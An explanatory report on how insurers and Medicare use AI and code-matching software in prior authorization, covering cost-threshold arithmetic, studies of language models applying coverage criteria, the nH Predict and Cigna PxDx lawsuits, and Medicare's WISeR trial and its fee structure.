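Suppose a treatment costs $10,000, so A = $10,000. The insurer expects a wrongful denial to cost it $2,000 on average in appeals, complaints and later medical bills, so D = $2,000. The cut-off is 10,000 / 12,000, or about 0.83. A request that scores 0.50 falls below it. Approving the request has an expected loss of $5,000, and denying it has an expected loss of $1,000. The insurer therefore saves money on average by denying such requests, even though the patient is as likely as not to need the treatment.

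If D also includes the harm to the patient and rises to $40,000, the cut-off falls to 10,000 / 50,000, or 0.20. Denying the request that scores 0.50 now has an expected loss of $20,000, while approving it still has one of $5,000. Every request that scores between 0.20 and 0.83 changes from denial to approval.

These figures are invented, but they show why an insurer's costs can lead it to a stricter cut-off than a patient would choose. A patient who becomes disabled after a wrongful denial bears most of the loss. If she changes plans the next year, another insurer pays for the complications. Penalties can narrow the gap, but they have little effect if regulators rarely detect the error. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection adds $1,000 to D and lowers the insurer's cut-off only from 0.83 to 0.77.

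The formula also assumes that s is the probability that the patient needs the care, so about 80% of patients whose requests score 0.80 should need it. If the developers trained the model on past approvals, s is instead the probability that a reviewer would have approved the request. Where reviewers were too strict, the scores are too low, and even a cut-off that gives full weight to the patient's harm will deny too many requests.

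Insurers mostly use scores to choose between approving a request and sending it to a person. Suppose a review costs $100 and the reviewer is always right. Automatic approval then saves the insurer money only when (1 − s) × $10,000 is less than $100, which means a score above 0.99. If AI summaries cut the cost of a review to $20, the cut-off rises to 0.998, so cheaper reviews give the insurer a reason to check more requests. Mello and colleagues describe a similar fear, that cheaper reviews could "supercharge a flawed process". Real reviewers also make mistakes, so some patients whose requests go to review will lose care that automatic approval would have given them.

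### Why appeals give poor feedback

An appeal can correct a wrong denial because an independent reviewer or the insurer itself reconsiders the decision, but patients don't appeal every denial. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the denials, and 80 of the appeals succeed. If the appeal decisions are right, the insurer wrongly denied 80 of the 100 appealed requests and rightly denied the other 20, but nobody has reconsidered the remaining 900.

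If an insurer denies 1,000 requests, people appeal 100 of the denials, and 80 appeals succeed, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, depending on how many of the 900 uncontested denials were correct. The 80% success rate describes only the denials that people chose to contest, so the data alone cannot narrow the range. The Medicare Advantage appeal figures for 2023 give almost the same range, from about 10% to 98%.

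A developer who needs a label for every case may mark the 900 uncontested denials as correct. If 270 of them were wrong, the training data would contain 350 wrongful denials, 270 of them mislabeled as correct. The mislabeled cases would come disproportionately from patients who lack time, a persistent doctor or a clear idea of why the insurer refused, because these patients are less likely to appeal. Mello and colleagues attribute the low number of appeals partly to denial letters that patients struggle to understand. A model trained on these labels could learn to treat denials as correct for patients who tend not to appeal.

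An insurer could learn much more from a random audit. If independent clinicians examined 200 of the 900 uncontested denials and found 60 wrong, the share of all 1,000 denials that were wrong would probably lie between 29% and 41%.

Denials also reduce the evidence available to insurers. When an insurer approves an MRI scan, it can later check whether the result changed the patient's treatment. If a denied scan never takes place, there is no result to check. The insurer's own staff may not make up for this missing evidence. Mello and colleagues point out that some tools learn from which outputs their users accept, so staff who fail to notice errors can make a tool worse over time.

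### How well language models apply coverage criteria

Most published tests use invented patients and evaluate models that AI companies have since replaced with stronger ones. The test scores therefore probably understate what current models can do, and the pattern of failures is more informative than the scores.

The most demanding test is *χ-Bench*, a simulation that Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) built with clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins Medicine. AI agents, models that can operate software over many steps, worked through 75 cases in a mock-up of 20 health care applications, using a handbook of 1,290 documents. In 25 cases, the agent acted for an insurer and had to check the plan's policy, carry the case through nurse and physician review, and issue a decision.

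Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the insurer's cases, passing 41.3% of its attempts. Over three attempts at each case, it passed 10 cases every time and failed 14 every time, so running the model again and comparing the answers would have exposed few of its errors. It passed 28.0% across all three kinds of work, which also included requesting approval and managing patients' care.

These pass rates do not measure the accuracy of coverage decisions. An agent failed a case if it missed any required element, so it could reach the right decision and still fail because of an incomplete form. Chen and colleagues also did not fully compare the agents with human reviewers. Their analysis of 5,886 failed attempts across all three kinds of work is more useful. Most commonly, agents found the relevant evidence but applied the criteria wrongly. They skipped required steps in 18.7% of failures and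 misread the text of the criteria in 13.2%.

The agent's performance depended heavily on the insurer's instructions. When the researchers removed the part of the handbook that set out insurers' procedures, the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the insurer's cases fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. Removing the medical library barely changed it. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.5 had to handle all 25 cases in one session, and its pass rate fell to 2.7% because it opened many cases at once and finished few of them.

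Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, tested models on a narrower skill, applying written criteria to a short list of facts. They took South Korea's national rules for 74 drug treatments for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer and wrote three cases for each: one in which the patient met every condition, one in which she clearly failed at least one, and one that lacked the facts needed to decide. For example, the rules cover topotecan for a cervical cancer that has returned if it is the patient's second line of treatment, so a case that did not state the line of treatment could not be decided.

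Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI classified between 77.9% and 88.7% of the 222 cases correctly. They recognised 93% to 99% of eligible patients and 87% to 97% of ineligible ones, but only 45% to 70% of the cases with missing facts, and classified most of the rest of those as eligible. In 196 of 235 errors, the model filled a gap in the record with an assumption. The instructions explicitly defined the "undeterminable" category, and a revised prompt that told the models to check each condition in turn made no significant difference.

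An assumption in the patient's favour can still cause harm, because Korea's insurer reviews claims after treatment and a hospital that relied on such an answer could later go unpaid. The test also gave the models tidy lists of facts, whereas real notes leave out much more. A tool that treats missing information as evidence could count it against the patient if its instructions put the burden of proof on the request.

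Missing facts also had a large effect in a test of bias. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as an insurer's medical reviewer in 19,900 simulated requests. Every patient had the same stage of mouth cancer and needed part of the tongue removed, and the researchers varied only details such as age, race, postcode and drug use. The model had to approve either a free flap, in which surgeons rebuild the tongue with living tissue from the forearm, or a cheaper skin graft.

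Among 30-year-old men, GPT-4o approved the flap for 73% of Asian men, 60% of white men and 30% of Black men. It approved the flap for 16% of 55-year-old heavy drinkers and 43% of people that age who did not smoke, drink or use drugs. The model's explanations sometimes mentioned age but never race or sex, so a regulator who read only the explanations would have missed the racial differences.

The gaps did not all run in the same direction. When the prompt gave a patient's race and social status but not sex, GPT-4o approved the flap for 57% of high-status Black patients and 24% of high-status white ones. The model's bias seems to depend on which details the prompt includes rather than reflect a fixed preference, which would make it hard for an insurer to correct with a simple adjustment. Wu and colleagues then added details of the tumour and stated that the flap should give better function.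 Approval rose to at least 98% for every combination of race, age and sex and every combination of race and social status, but reached only 60% for users of illicit drugs. Because the added text nearly gave the model the answer, the result shows that good clinical information can reduce bias, but not how much a typical clinic's notes would reduce it.

Clinics can also use language models to write the requests that insurers' systems read. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had three models write letters for 45 invented cases. The 135 letters averaged more than 97% of the available points for clinical content and structure, and the researchers found no invented clinical facts in them. But many lacked billing codes or did not state how long the approval should last. A letter with an excellent medical argument can therefore still be held up by an insurer's simple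 code-matching rule.

### Predicting denials and appeals

Models that predict insurers' decisions can score well without judging whether a patient needs care. Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, built a model to help health care providers see which bills an insurer was likely to refuse. They used 99,079 synthetic claims, 27.4% of which were rejected or only partly paid. They fitted the model, a large set of small decision trees, to about 79,000 of the claims and tested it on the rest. It estimates each claim's probability of denial and predicts a denial if that probability is 0.5 or above.

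The model gave a randomly chosen denied claim a higher score than a randomly chosen paid one 90% of the time. Of the claims it flagged, 80% were denials, and it caught 76% of all denials. In the test set of 19,816 claims, it raised about 1,000 false alarms and missed about 1,300 denials. Because the claims were synthetic, the results partly measure how well the model recovered the patterns built into the data.

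Campos and colleagues added language models that explain each prediction and cite the insurer's policies. The system also recalculates the probability after a change to the claim, such as adding an approved prior authorization, so billing staff can see which changes might help. A check confirmed 214 of 216 policy citations, but the policies were fictional. Even a correct citation does not show that the policy caused the denial, because the score comes from the tree model and the system looks up the policy separately.

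*Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) used real decisions from external appeals in New York and California. The task was to predict whether an independent reviewer would overturn a denial, using only what a patient would know before appealing. Many case summaries revealed the result, so Gartner marked the background passages in 1,000 of them by hand and trained a small model to extract such passages from all 73,987.

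The best predictor, a small language model trained first on medical text and then on past outcomes, correctly predicted whether reviewers would uphold a denial in 74.0% of 9,745 test cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which received two worked examples and no further training, was right in 53.2%. Reviewers had upheld 53.1% of the denials in the test set, so a program that always predicted "upheld" would have done almost as well as GPT-4o-mini.

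Some of those errors were unavoidable, because the short descriptions left out contracts, medical records and often the type of insurance. Others could reflect disagreement among reviewers. Gartner's data come mostly from people over 50 with commercial insurance, and only from those who pursued an external appeal.

Gartner intended the model to help patients decide whether an appeal is worth the effort, and to help regulators speed up cases that are likely to succeed. The paper warns against reading the model's predictions as what patients deserve, because past decisions contain biases that the data cannot correct. It also warns that someone could use the model to partly automate appeal reviews. An insurer that did so would deny appeals that resemble past losing ones, including any that lost because of a reviewer's mistake.

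## What is known about insurers' systems in use

Most public evidence on the systems insurers use comes from journalists, a Senate inquiry and lawsuits, and most of it concerns two tools. One is nH Predict, naviHealth's tool for forecasting care after a hospital stay. Critics say that staff treated its forecasts as limits on care. The other is PxDx, Cigna's code-matching system, and critics say that doctors using it signed denials without looking at patients' records.

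### How naviHealth uses nH Predict

naviHealth began reviewing nursing facility care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage members in July 2019. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare's parent company, bought naviHealth in May 2020. The group renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. naviHealth has also worked for other insurers, including Humana.

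Patients suing Humana say the tool compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients, according to the summary of their claims in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order*. The comparison group contains about six million patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

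UnitedHealth Group's court brief, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), describes the output of nH Predict in detail. The tool estimates how long a patient will stay in the nursing facility, how much therapy they will get there and how much function they may regain. It also estimates their risk of returning to hospital and the help they will need afterwards, and it shows where similar patients went when they left.

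About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, work for naviHealth. They use nH Predict's forecasts to plan each patient's discharge and to help choose the date of the next coverage review. At that review, a coordinator collects the facility's records and either extends coverage or passes the case to one of about 122 physician medical directors. Coordinators cannot deny care. According to UnitedHealth Group, the medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict when they deny coverage.

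UnitedHealth's main defence is that the tool guides care and does not decide coverage. This defence rests on written declarations that the company filed with the court, and no trial has tested them. But even if the declarations are accurate, a forecast that helps to set review dates can affect coverage. If the tool predicts 16 days for a man with a broken hip and 30 days for his neighbour, and a coordinator schedules their reviews for days 14 and 28, the first man could be denied coverage two weeks earlier, even if a doctor applies the same criteria to both.

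According to Potter's summary of a March 2023 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, internal documents showed that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a forecast of 16 days, 1% is less than four hours, so the target presumably applied to averages across many patients. If so, a coordinator who let one patient stay longer than projected could meet the target only if others left sooner.

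If the target worked as STAT reported, it is the best evidence that the forecasts were more than guidance. The target would have given coordinators a reason to send a case to a medical director close to the projected date, regardless of what the therapist had written. It does not show how the medical directors then decided.

### Denial rates in the Senate report

The Senate subcommittee's 2024 report on Medicare Advantage, which also described CVS's model for approving admissions, gives UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for prior authorization of care after a hospital stay:

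| Year | Share of requests denied |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% |
| 2022 | 22.7% |

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge cited the report and wrote that the denial rate more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the critics' account, but the figures do not separate the tool's effect from the contractor's. naviHealth also brought new reviewers, training and procedures, any of which could have raised denials.

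The rates also cover care after a hospital stay in inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, as well as in nursing facilities, and UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for the first two. The year 2020 is a poor baseline too, because insurers relaxed many reviews early in the pandemic.

UnitedHealth states in its brief that care coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of their prior authorization reviews since May 2023. This helps the critics because it suggests that coordinators used it before then, when the denial rate was climbing. The company maintains that medical directors never relied on it to deny prior authorization requests.

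### The lawsuits over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Patients sued Humana in Kentucky the same year. Both suits are proposed class actions.

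The Minnesota complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Potter identifies this complaint as the source of the "90% error rate" that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict. Together, the two figures amount to fewer than two reversals per thousand denials, so the 90% is not an error rate for all denials.

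Medicare law has narrowed both cases. Patients who dispute a Medicare benefit must normally use Medicare's appeals process, and federal law overrides most state-law claims against Medicare Advantage plans. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the Minnesota claims on that ground. He let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed because they depend only on UnitedHealthcare's documents. Those documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the question is whether the company kept that promise.

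The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky reasoned similarly. It found that the patients could prove breach of contract without showing that Humana should have paid for anyone's care, and it let part of the case continue. The proposed class for that claim includes everyone who bought Humana's Medicare Advantage plans, even people who never asked for care. The patients argue that the class members paid for individual review and received something worth less.

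The cases have therefore survived by avoiding the medical question. If the patients win, the court will have found that the insurers broke a promise about who makes decisions, but not that a particular patient needed another week in a nursing facility or that nH Predict was inaccurate.

Compensation is in dispute for the same reason. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The patients replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that the company had raised the defence too late, because it had known since 2023 that they were claiming back overpaid premiums.

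### What the courts have ordered UnitedHealth to disclose

By February 2026 UnitedHealth had handed over nearly 55,000 pages. On 9 March the magistrate judge ordered it to produce much more, including:

- policies on nursing facility reviews since January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealthcare began to use the tool
- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions
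- any savings on care after hospital stays that the company projected when it bought naviHealth
- records since November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors
- documents from the company's AI Review Board about its oversight of the tool.

The fourth item could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to staff who missed it. But company documents usually stay private until one side files them in court, so the public knows much less than the patients' lawyers do.

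The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled that UnitedHealth does not have to produce the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines on which nH Predict is based, because the court did not consider them relevant to a contract claim.

In the Humana case, the company had delivered 14 batches of documents by July 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026). Three former naviHealth employees represented by the patients' lawyers had also begun to hand over documents. Their evidence could be valuable, because the patients allege that staff who departed from the nH Predict tool's forecasts faced discipline or dismissal. The patients also allege that Humana refused to show them their nH Predict reports. If so, patients could not dispute the forecast when they appealed the end of their coverage.

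They also allege that after a patient won an appeal, Humana and naviHealth would request updated records and issue a new denial, which forced the patient to start again. They say that Humana agreed to pay claims that reached an administrative law judge, so that no case went on to the highest level of Medicare's appeals. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a Cigna system that reviews claims for care patients have already received. It checks whether Cigna accepts the diagnosis coded on a claim as a reason for the procedure. If the codes do not match, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, who can deny it along with many others in a batch.

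In March 2023, ProPublica revealed from internal company documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. One medical director reportedly denied 60,000 claims in a single month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). She would have had less than ten seconds for each claim even if she had worked on nothing else for 160 hours.

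Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, the doctors were approving the computer's result. Some denials may still have been correct, since some code pairs may almost never justify payment, and a doctor may reasonably see no need to reconsider the same pair 500 times. But the doctors did not read the notes, which could have corrected a misleading code.

Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said that the lawsuits rested on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. It has also said publicly that PxDx is not AI but a simple way of sorting claims by their codes, and that PxDx does not deny anyone care because patients have already had the treatment. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

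Cigna's claim that PxDx is not AI is reasonable if AI means software that learns from data, since PxDx applies a fixed list. Its denial that PxDx is an algorithm is harder to accept, because a fixed rule for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. These labels make little difference to the main complaint, which is that doctors signed off on decisions without exercising the judgement Cigna had promised. A patient who is billed for a test she has already had may put off the next one.

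PxDx also complicates the privacy argument about insurers' AI because it needs only claims data, which insurers have always held. Stricter limits on clinical records would not have changed it, and the patients complain that Cigna looked at too little of the record.

In July 2023 Cigna members sued in federal court in California, alleging that state law required individual review of their claims. On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed every plaintiff's claim for benefits under ERISA, the federal law on workplace plans. He also ruled that three of the six named patients could not sue over PxDx at all. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna had submitted an affidavit from one of its doctors and that the judge accepted the company's argument that the three lacked standing. Patients generally face this difficulty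 because only the insurer knows which process handled a claim.

A fourth patient, Abdulhussein Abbas, left the case by agreement with Cigna on 12 August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch remain in the case. They can still seek other remedies under ERISA, such as an order that Cigna change its practices, and sue under California's unfair competition law.

Discovery in the class action over Cigna's PxDx system has been much larger than in the nH Predict cases. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and several of its witnesses had testified, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The same people are witnesses in a second PxDx class action in Connecticut. The two sides postponed the last major deposition of a company representative until mid-October.

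### Where the cases stand

In each case the next major step is class certification, in which a judge decides whether a few patients may sue for everyone affected.

| Case | What the patients can still argue | Patients' motion for certification | Insurer's response | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth (Minnesota), nH Predict | Breach of contract and of good faith | Due 31 December 2026 | Due 4 March 2027 | Ready by December 2027 |
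| Humana (Kentucky), nH Predict | Mainly that it broke its contract by using the tool | Due 15 October 2026 | Due 13 January 2027 | No date yet |
| Cigna (California), PxDx | ERISA remedies other than benefits, and unfair competition | 29 October 2026, as both sides proposed | 11 January 2027, as proposed | Planned for November 2027 |

The Minnesota dates come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), and the Kentucky dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026). No court has yet decided whether either tool led to a wrongful denial. If a judge refuses class certification, only a handful of people will remain in the case. Their individual losses may not justify the cost of a trial, and most of the evidence may never become public.

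### What the Medicare Advantage figures can show

Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023, or almost two for each member. Traditional Medicare, which requires approval for few services, made fewer than 400,000 such decisions, about one for every hundred people. The private plans denied 3.2 million requests, or 6.4%, according to figures Potter collected.

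About one denial in eight was appealed that year, and about four in five appeals succeeded. That amounts to roughly 380,000 appeals and more than 300,000 cases in which an insurer first denied care and later agreed to cover it. The other 2.8 million denials were not appealed.

The totals cannot isolate the effect of AI, because they combine decisions by nurses, doctors, code lists and trained models. A 2024 federal rule has required insurers to publish their own figures since March 2026. Becker's *Insurers' prior authorization commitments, 1 year in* lists the required items as approval and denial rates, decision times and the results of appeals. Insurers do not have to report whether software recommended a decision. Medicare Advantage insurers report by contract, and a contract can cover many thousands of members and every kind of care. Such totals don't show whether the insurers with the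 highest denial rates use more AI, review riskier services or have stricter doctors.

To measure a tool's effect, an insurer would have to compare similar requests that its staff handled with and without the tool. It could easily do this while introducing the tool, for example by starting in half of its regions. None of the insurers in these cases has published such a comparison.

### How much AI insurers say they use

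Insurers speak more freely about AI to investors and business reporters than to patients. UnitedHealth told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that it was using about 1,000 AI applications across its insurance, pharmacy and care businesses. This figure is a measure of how widely the company has adopted AI but not of how much AI affects coverage, because a program that transcribes phone calls counts the same as one that sorts a million claims.

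Tahir and Norman report in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that executives at nearly every major health insurer told Wall Street analysts in 2026 that using AI in coverage decisions would help save money. Savings could come from needing fewer reviewers, paying for less care, or both. Only paying for less care would directly hurt patients, and the remarks are not enough to tell which the executives had in mind. They do undercut any suggestion that insurers are adopting these tools only to speed up approvals. Medicare is also testing AI prior authorization in its traditional programme.

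### The 2025 pledge

In June 2025, dozens of insurers joined the Trump administration in announcing their voluntary pledge to simplify prior authorization in plans that cover 257 million Americans. The insurers promised to adopt a standard electronic process by 2027, require approval for fewer services and explain their decisions better. They also aimed to give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time, and they affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review any request that an insurer refused on clinical grounds.

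Insurers' promise of speed gives them a reason to automate approvals, because they can't approve most requests within seconds without software. Their promise of clinical review keeps a person involved in denials, but it sets no minimum review time and doesn't specify what the person must read. The doctors who signed Cigna's PxDx denials were medical professionals, so a process like that could arguably satisfy the wording of the promise.

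A year later, the trade association AHIP said plans had eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, an 11% reduction. But *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that some insurers declined to sign an updated commitment in 2026 and said they would not carry out every part of the original. Greg Murphy, a Republican congressman and physician who had appeared at the pledge's launch, said it had "no teeth".

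Insurers compiled the 11% figure themselves, and Becker's notes that some companies did not explain which services their cuts affected. An insurer that drops prior authorization for services it nearly always approved saves clinics paperwork but prevents few denials. The American Hospital Association reported in September 2025 that 95% of hospitals were spending more staff time on prior authorization than a year before. That survey came too early to test the pledge, but it shows how hospitals viewed the situation at the start.

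Cutting approval requirements will also distort the denial rates that insurers now publish. If an insurer denies 10 of 100 requests and then stops requiring approval for 11 that it always granted, its denial rate rises from 10% to 11.2%, even though it still denies 10. Changes in denial rates after 2025 will therefore be weak evidence for or against AI.

### What the evidence establishes and what people infer from it

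UnitedHealth acknowledges that its staff use nH Predict and that the tool's forecasts help set the dates of coverage reviews. Cigna acknowledges using PxDx but disputes ProPublica's account of it. UnitedHealthcare's denials of care after hospital stays doubled between 2020 and 2022. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal.

Showing that the tools caused wrongful denials also requires showing that a tool changed what staff did, that the change led to denials that would not otherwise have happened, and that those denials were medically wrong. STAT's report of a 1% target supports the first point. The rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials supports the second only weakly, because so much else changed at the same time. The evidence for the third is the successful appeals, which are a small and self-selected group. It is reasonable to suspect that nH Predict shortened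 some stays that should have continued, but the number is unknown.

The Minnesota case might have produced a better test of whether nH Predict increases denials. naviHealth reviews stays in nursing facilities, where it uses the tool, and in rehabilitation hospitals, where it says it does not. If denials rose much faster in the nursing facilities after July 2019, the tool would be a more likely cause than naviHealth's general strictness. But the judge ruled that documents on practices at the other facilities were irrelevant, because the patients had no evidence that naviHealth used the tool there. The ruling makes sense for a contract claim, though it probably deprives the patients of the natural comparison group.

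There is even less evidence for the claim that insurers trained these tools on clinical records they had obtained for payment. The claim does not apply to PxDx, which has no training data. It is plausible for nH Predict, because the tool compares patients' physical function. Ordinary bills contain little information about this, so the developers probably had some clinical information on the six million people in the database. They could have obtained it from insurers that hired naviHealth to review care, from nursing facilities, or by buying de-identified data. The legal position differs for each source, and no public document in the lawsuits identifies which one they used. The Minnesota case is unlikely to settle the question, because the court excused UnitedHealth from producing the tool's data.

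## Medicare's trial of AI prior authorization

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a federal trial that began on 1 January 2026, brings AI-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS sets the coverage rules, and private technology companies review the requests. The trial will run until the end of 2031 unless Congress or CMS stops it. Private insurers have disclosed little about their systems, even under court order. The trial has generated far more public evidence because the payer is the government, which is subject to public-records law.

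### What the trial covers

Traditional Medicare previously required advance approval for only a short list of services, such as certain outpatient procedures and repeated ambulance trips. WISeR adds 13 services, including epidural steroid injections for pain, electrical nerve stimulators, fusion of the neck vertebrae, and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) explains that the agency looked for services that were prone to waste or fraud, already had written coverage rules, and were rarely urgent. Skin substitutes are an obvious target, with spending that ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*.

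Each state has one review company: Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington, Zyter in Arizona, and Cohere Health and Humata Health in the other two. CMS describes participation as voluntary, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that it is voluntary only for the companies.

Doctors can ask for approval in advance or provide the care first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays it. If they provide the care first, they have 45 days to send the patient's records after the company asks for them. If they send nothing, Medicare denies the bill.

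### From request to refusal

Software may approve a request on its own. Before a company refuses one on medical grounds, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review it and "confirm that it does not meet Medicare coverage criteria". These clinicians work for the review companies. The word "confirm" suggests that they check a finding the software has already made, much as Cigna's doctors signed off on PxDx's results, although CMS requires an actual medical review.

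CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor may resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. Since July 2026, companies have had to exempt doctors who made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved.

A patient can't appeal the refusal itself, because Medicare allows appeals only after it denies a claim. Before that can happen, the doctor must warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay, provide the care and submit the claim. A patient who can't risk paying for a nerve stimulator therefore can't appeal and can only hope that another submission succeeds.

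### A fee for each refusal that stands

CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse care. It calculates the fee for each refusal as follows:

fee = average Medicare payment × (1 − earlier denial rate) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average payment comes from recent claims for the same service in the same area. The earlier denial rate is the share of those claims that Medicare rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the trial, so CMS does not pay for savings it would have made anyway. Suppose a service costs Medicare $10,000 on average and the earlier denial rate was 3%. The fee then depends on the company's quality score:

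| Quality score | Multiplier | Fee for one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $2,425 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $2,304 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $2,183 |

The company earns nothing for an approval. If it refuses 100 doubtful requests and doctors get 30 of the refusals reversed, it earns $169,750 at the top quality score, before the cost of its reviews. Falling from the top quality band to the bottom cuts its fees by 10%, which it could recover by making 11% more refusals that stand. The fee formula is therefore a weak deterrent to wrongful refusals. CMS's power to withhold all payment or expel a company is a stronger deterrent. A Courthouse News report on a lawsuit over the trial gives the company's share as up to 20%, but the guide sets it at 25%.

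A private insurer on a fixed payment keeps all the savings from a refusal but may have to pay for complications later. A WISeR company keeps at most a quarter of the savings and never pays for the patient's care, even if the refusal was wrong. It does risk losing its fee.

CMS cancels the fee for a refusal if the company approves a resubmission that arrives within 120 days, or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. If the patient gives up, the company keeps the fee. CMS treats a later resubmission as a new request, so the earlier refusal can still earn a fee even if the company approves the new request. The companies may also refuse requests because of technical errors, and the guide's conditions for payment do not exclude those refusals. However, CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the fee as payment for refusing requests that fail the coverage criteria.

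### What records the companies receive

A review company receives the patient's name and Medicare number, the doctor's request and the supporting notes. When it reviews a bill, it receives the full claim and can ask for medical records. It also receives monthly claims from doctors who have an exemption, to check whether they still qualify for it. It must send its decisions to the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims and keep the documents needed for appeals.

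Each company is a business associate of CMS under HIPAA and may use the records only as its contract allows or the law requires. CMS's policies also limit the companies' access to identifiable information and their use of it, according to what appears to be a CMS FAQ posted by Warren County, New Jersey.

The HIPAA contract determines whether a company may train a model on the records, or remove the identifiers and keep a copy. In a records request attached to its March 2026 lawsuit, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked CMS for these contracts and any other data-sharing agreements (EFF, 2026). EFF's inventory of the documents released so far includes the companies' participation agreements and 66 applications to join the trial, but not the HIPAA contracts, so it is unknown whether they permit training.

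CMS looked for companies that already managed prior authorization for other payers, and the requests they review for Medicare could help them train models for those clients. Such training would be hard to justify under HIPAA unless a company's contract let it de-identify the records first. Unlike a small hospital negotiating with a large insurer, CMS has the bargaining power to forbid both training and de-identification.

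### The first three months

About a month before the trial began, Innovaccer, which reviews requests in Ohio, told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Cohen draws on about 1,000 pages that EFF released in September. CMS refused to delay the start. Ohio's early approval rates are therefore not evidence of how well the company's AI judged requests.

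EFF published more than 800 further pages on 27 October, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced. They include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek article, describes what CMS told each of them:

- Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some of them 23 days old.
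- Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients by late February.
- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following CMS's guidance.
- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline of 5 February to open its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its payments.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said had not affected clinical review.

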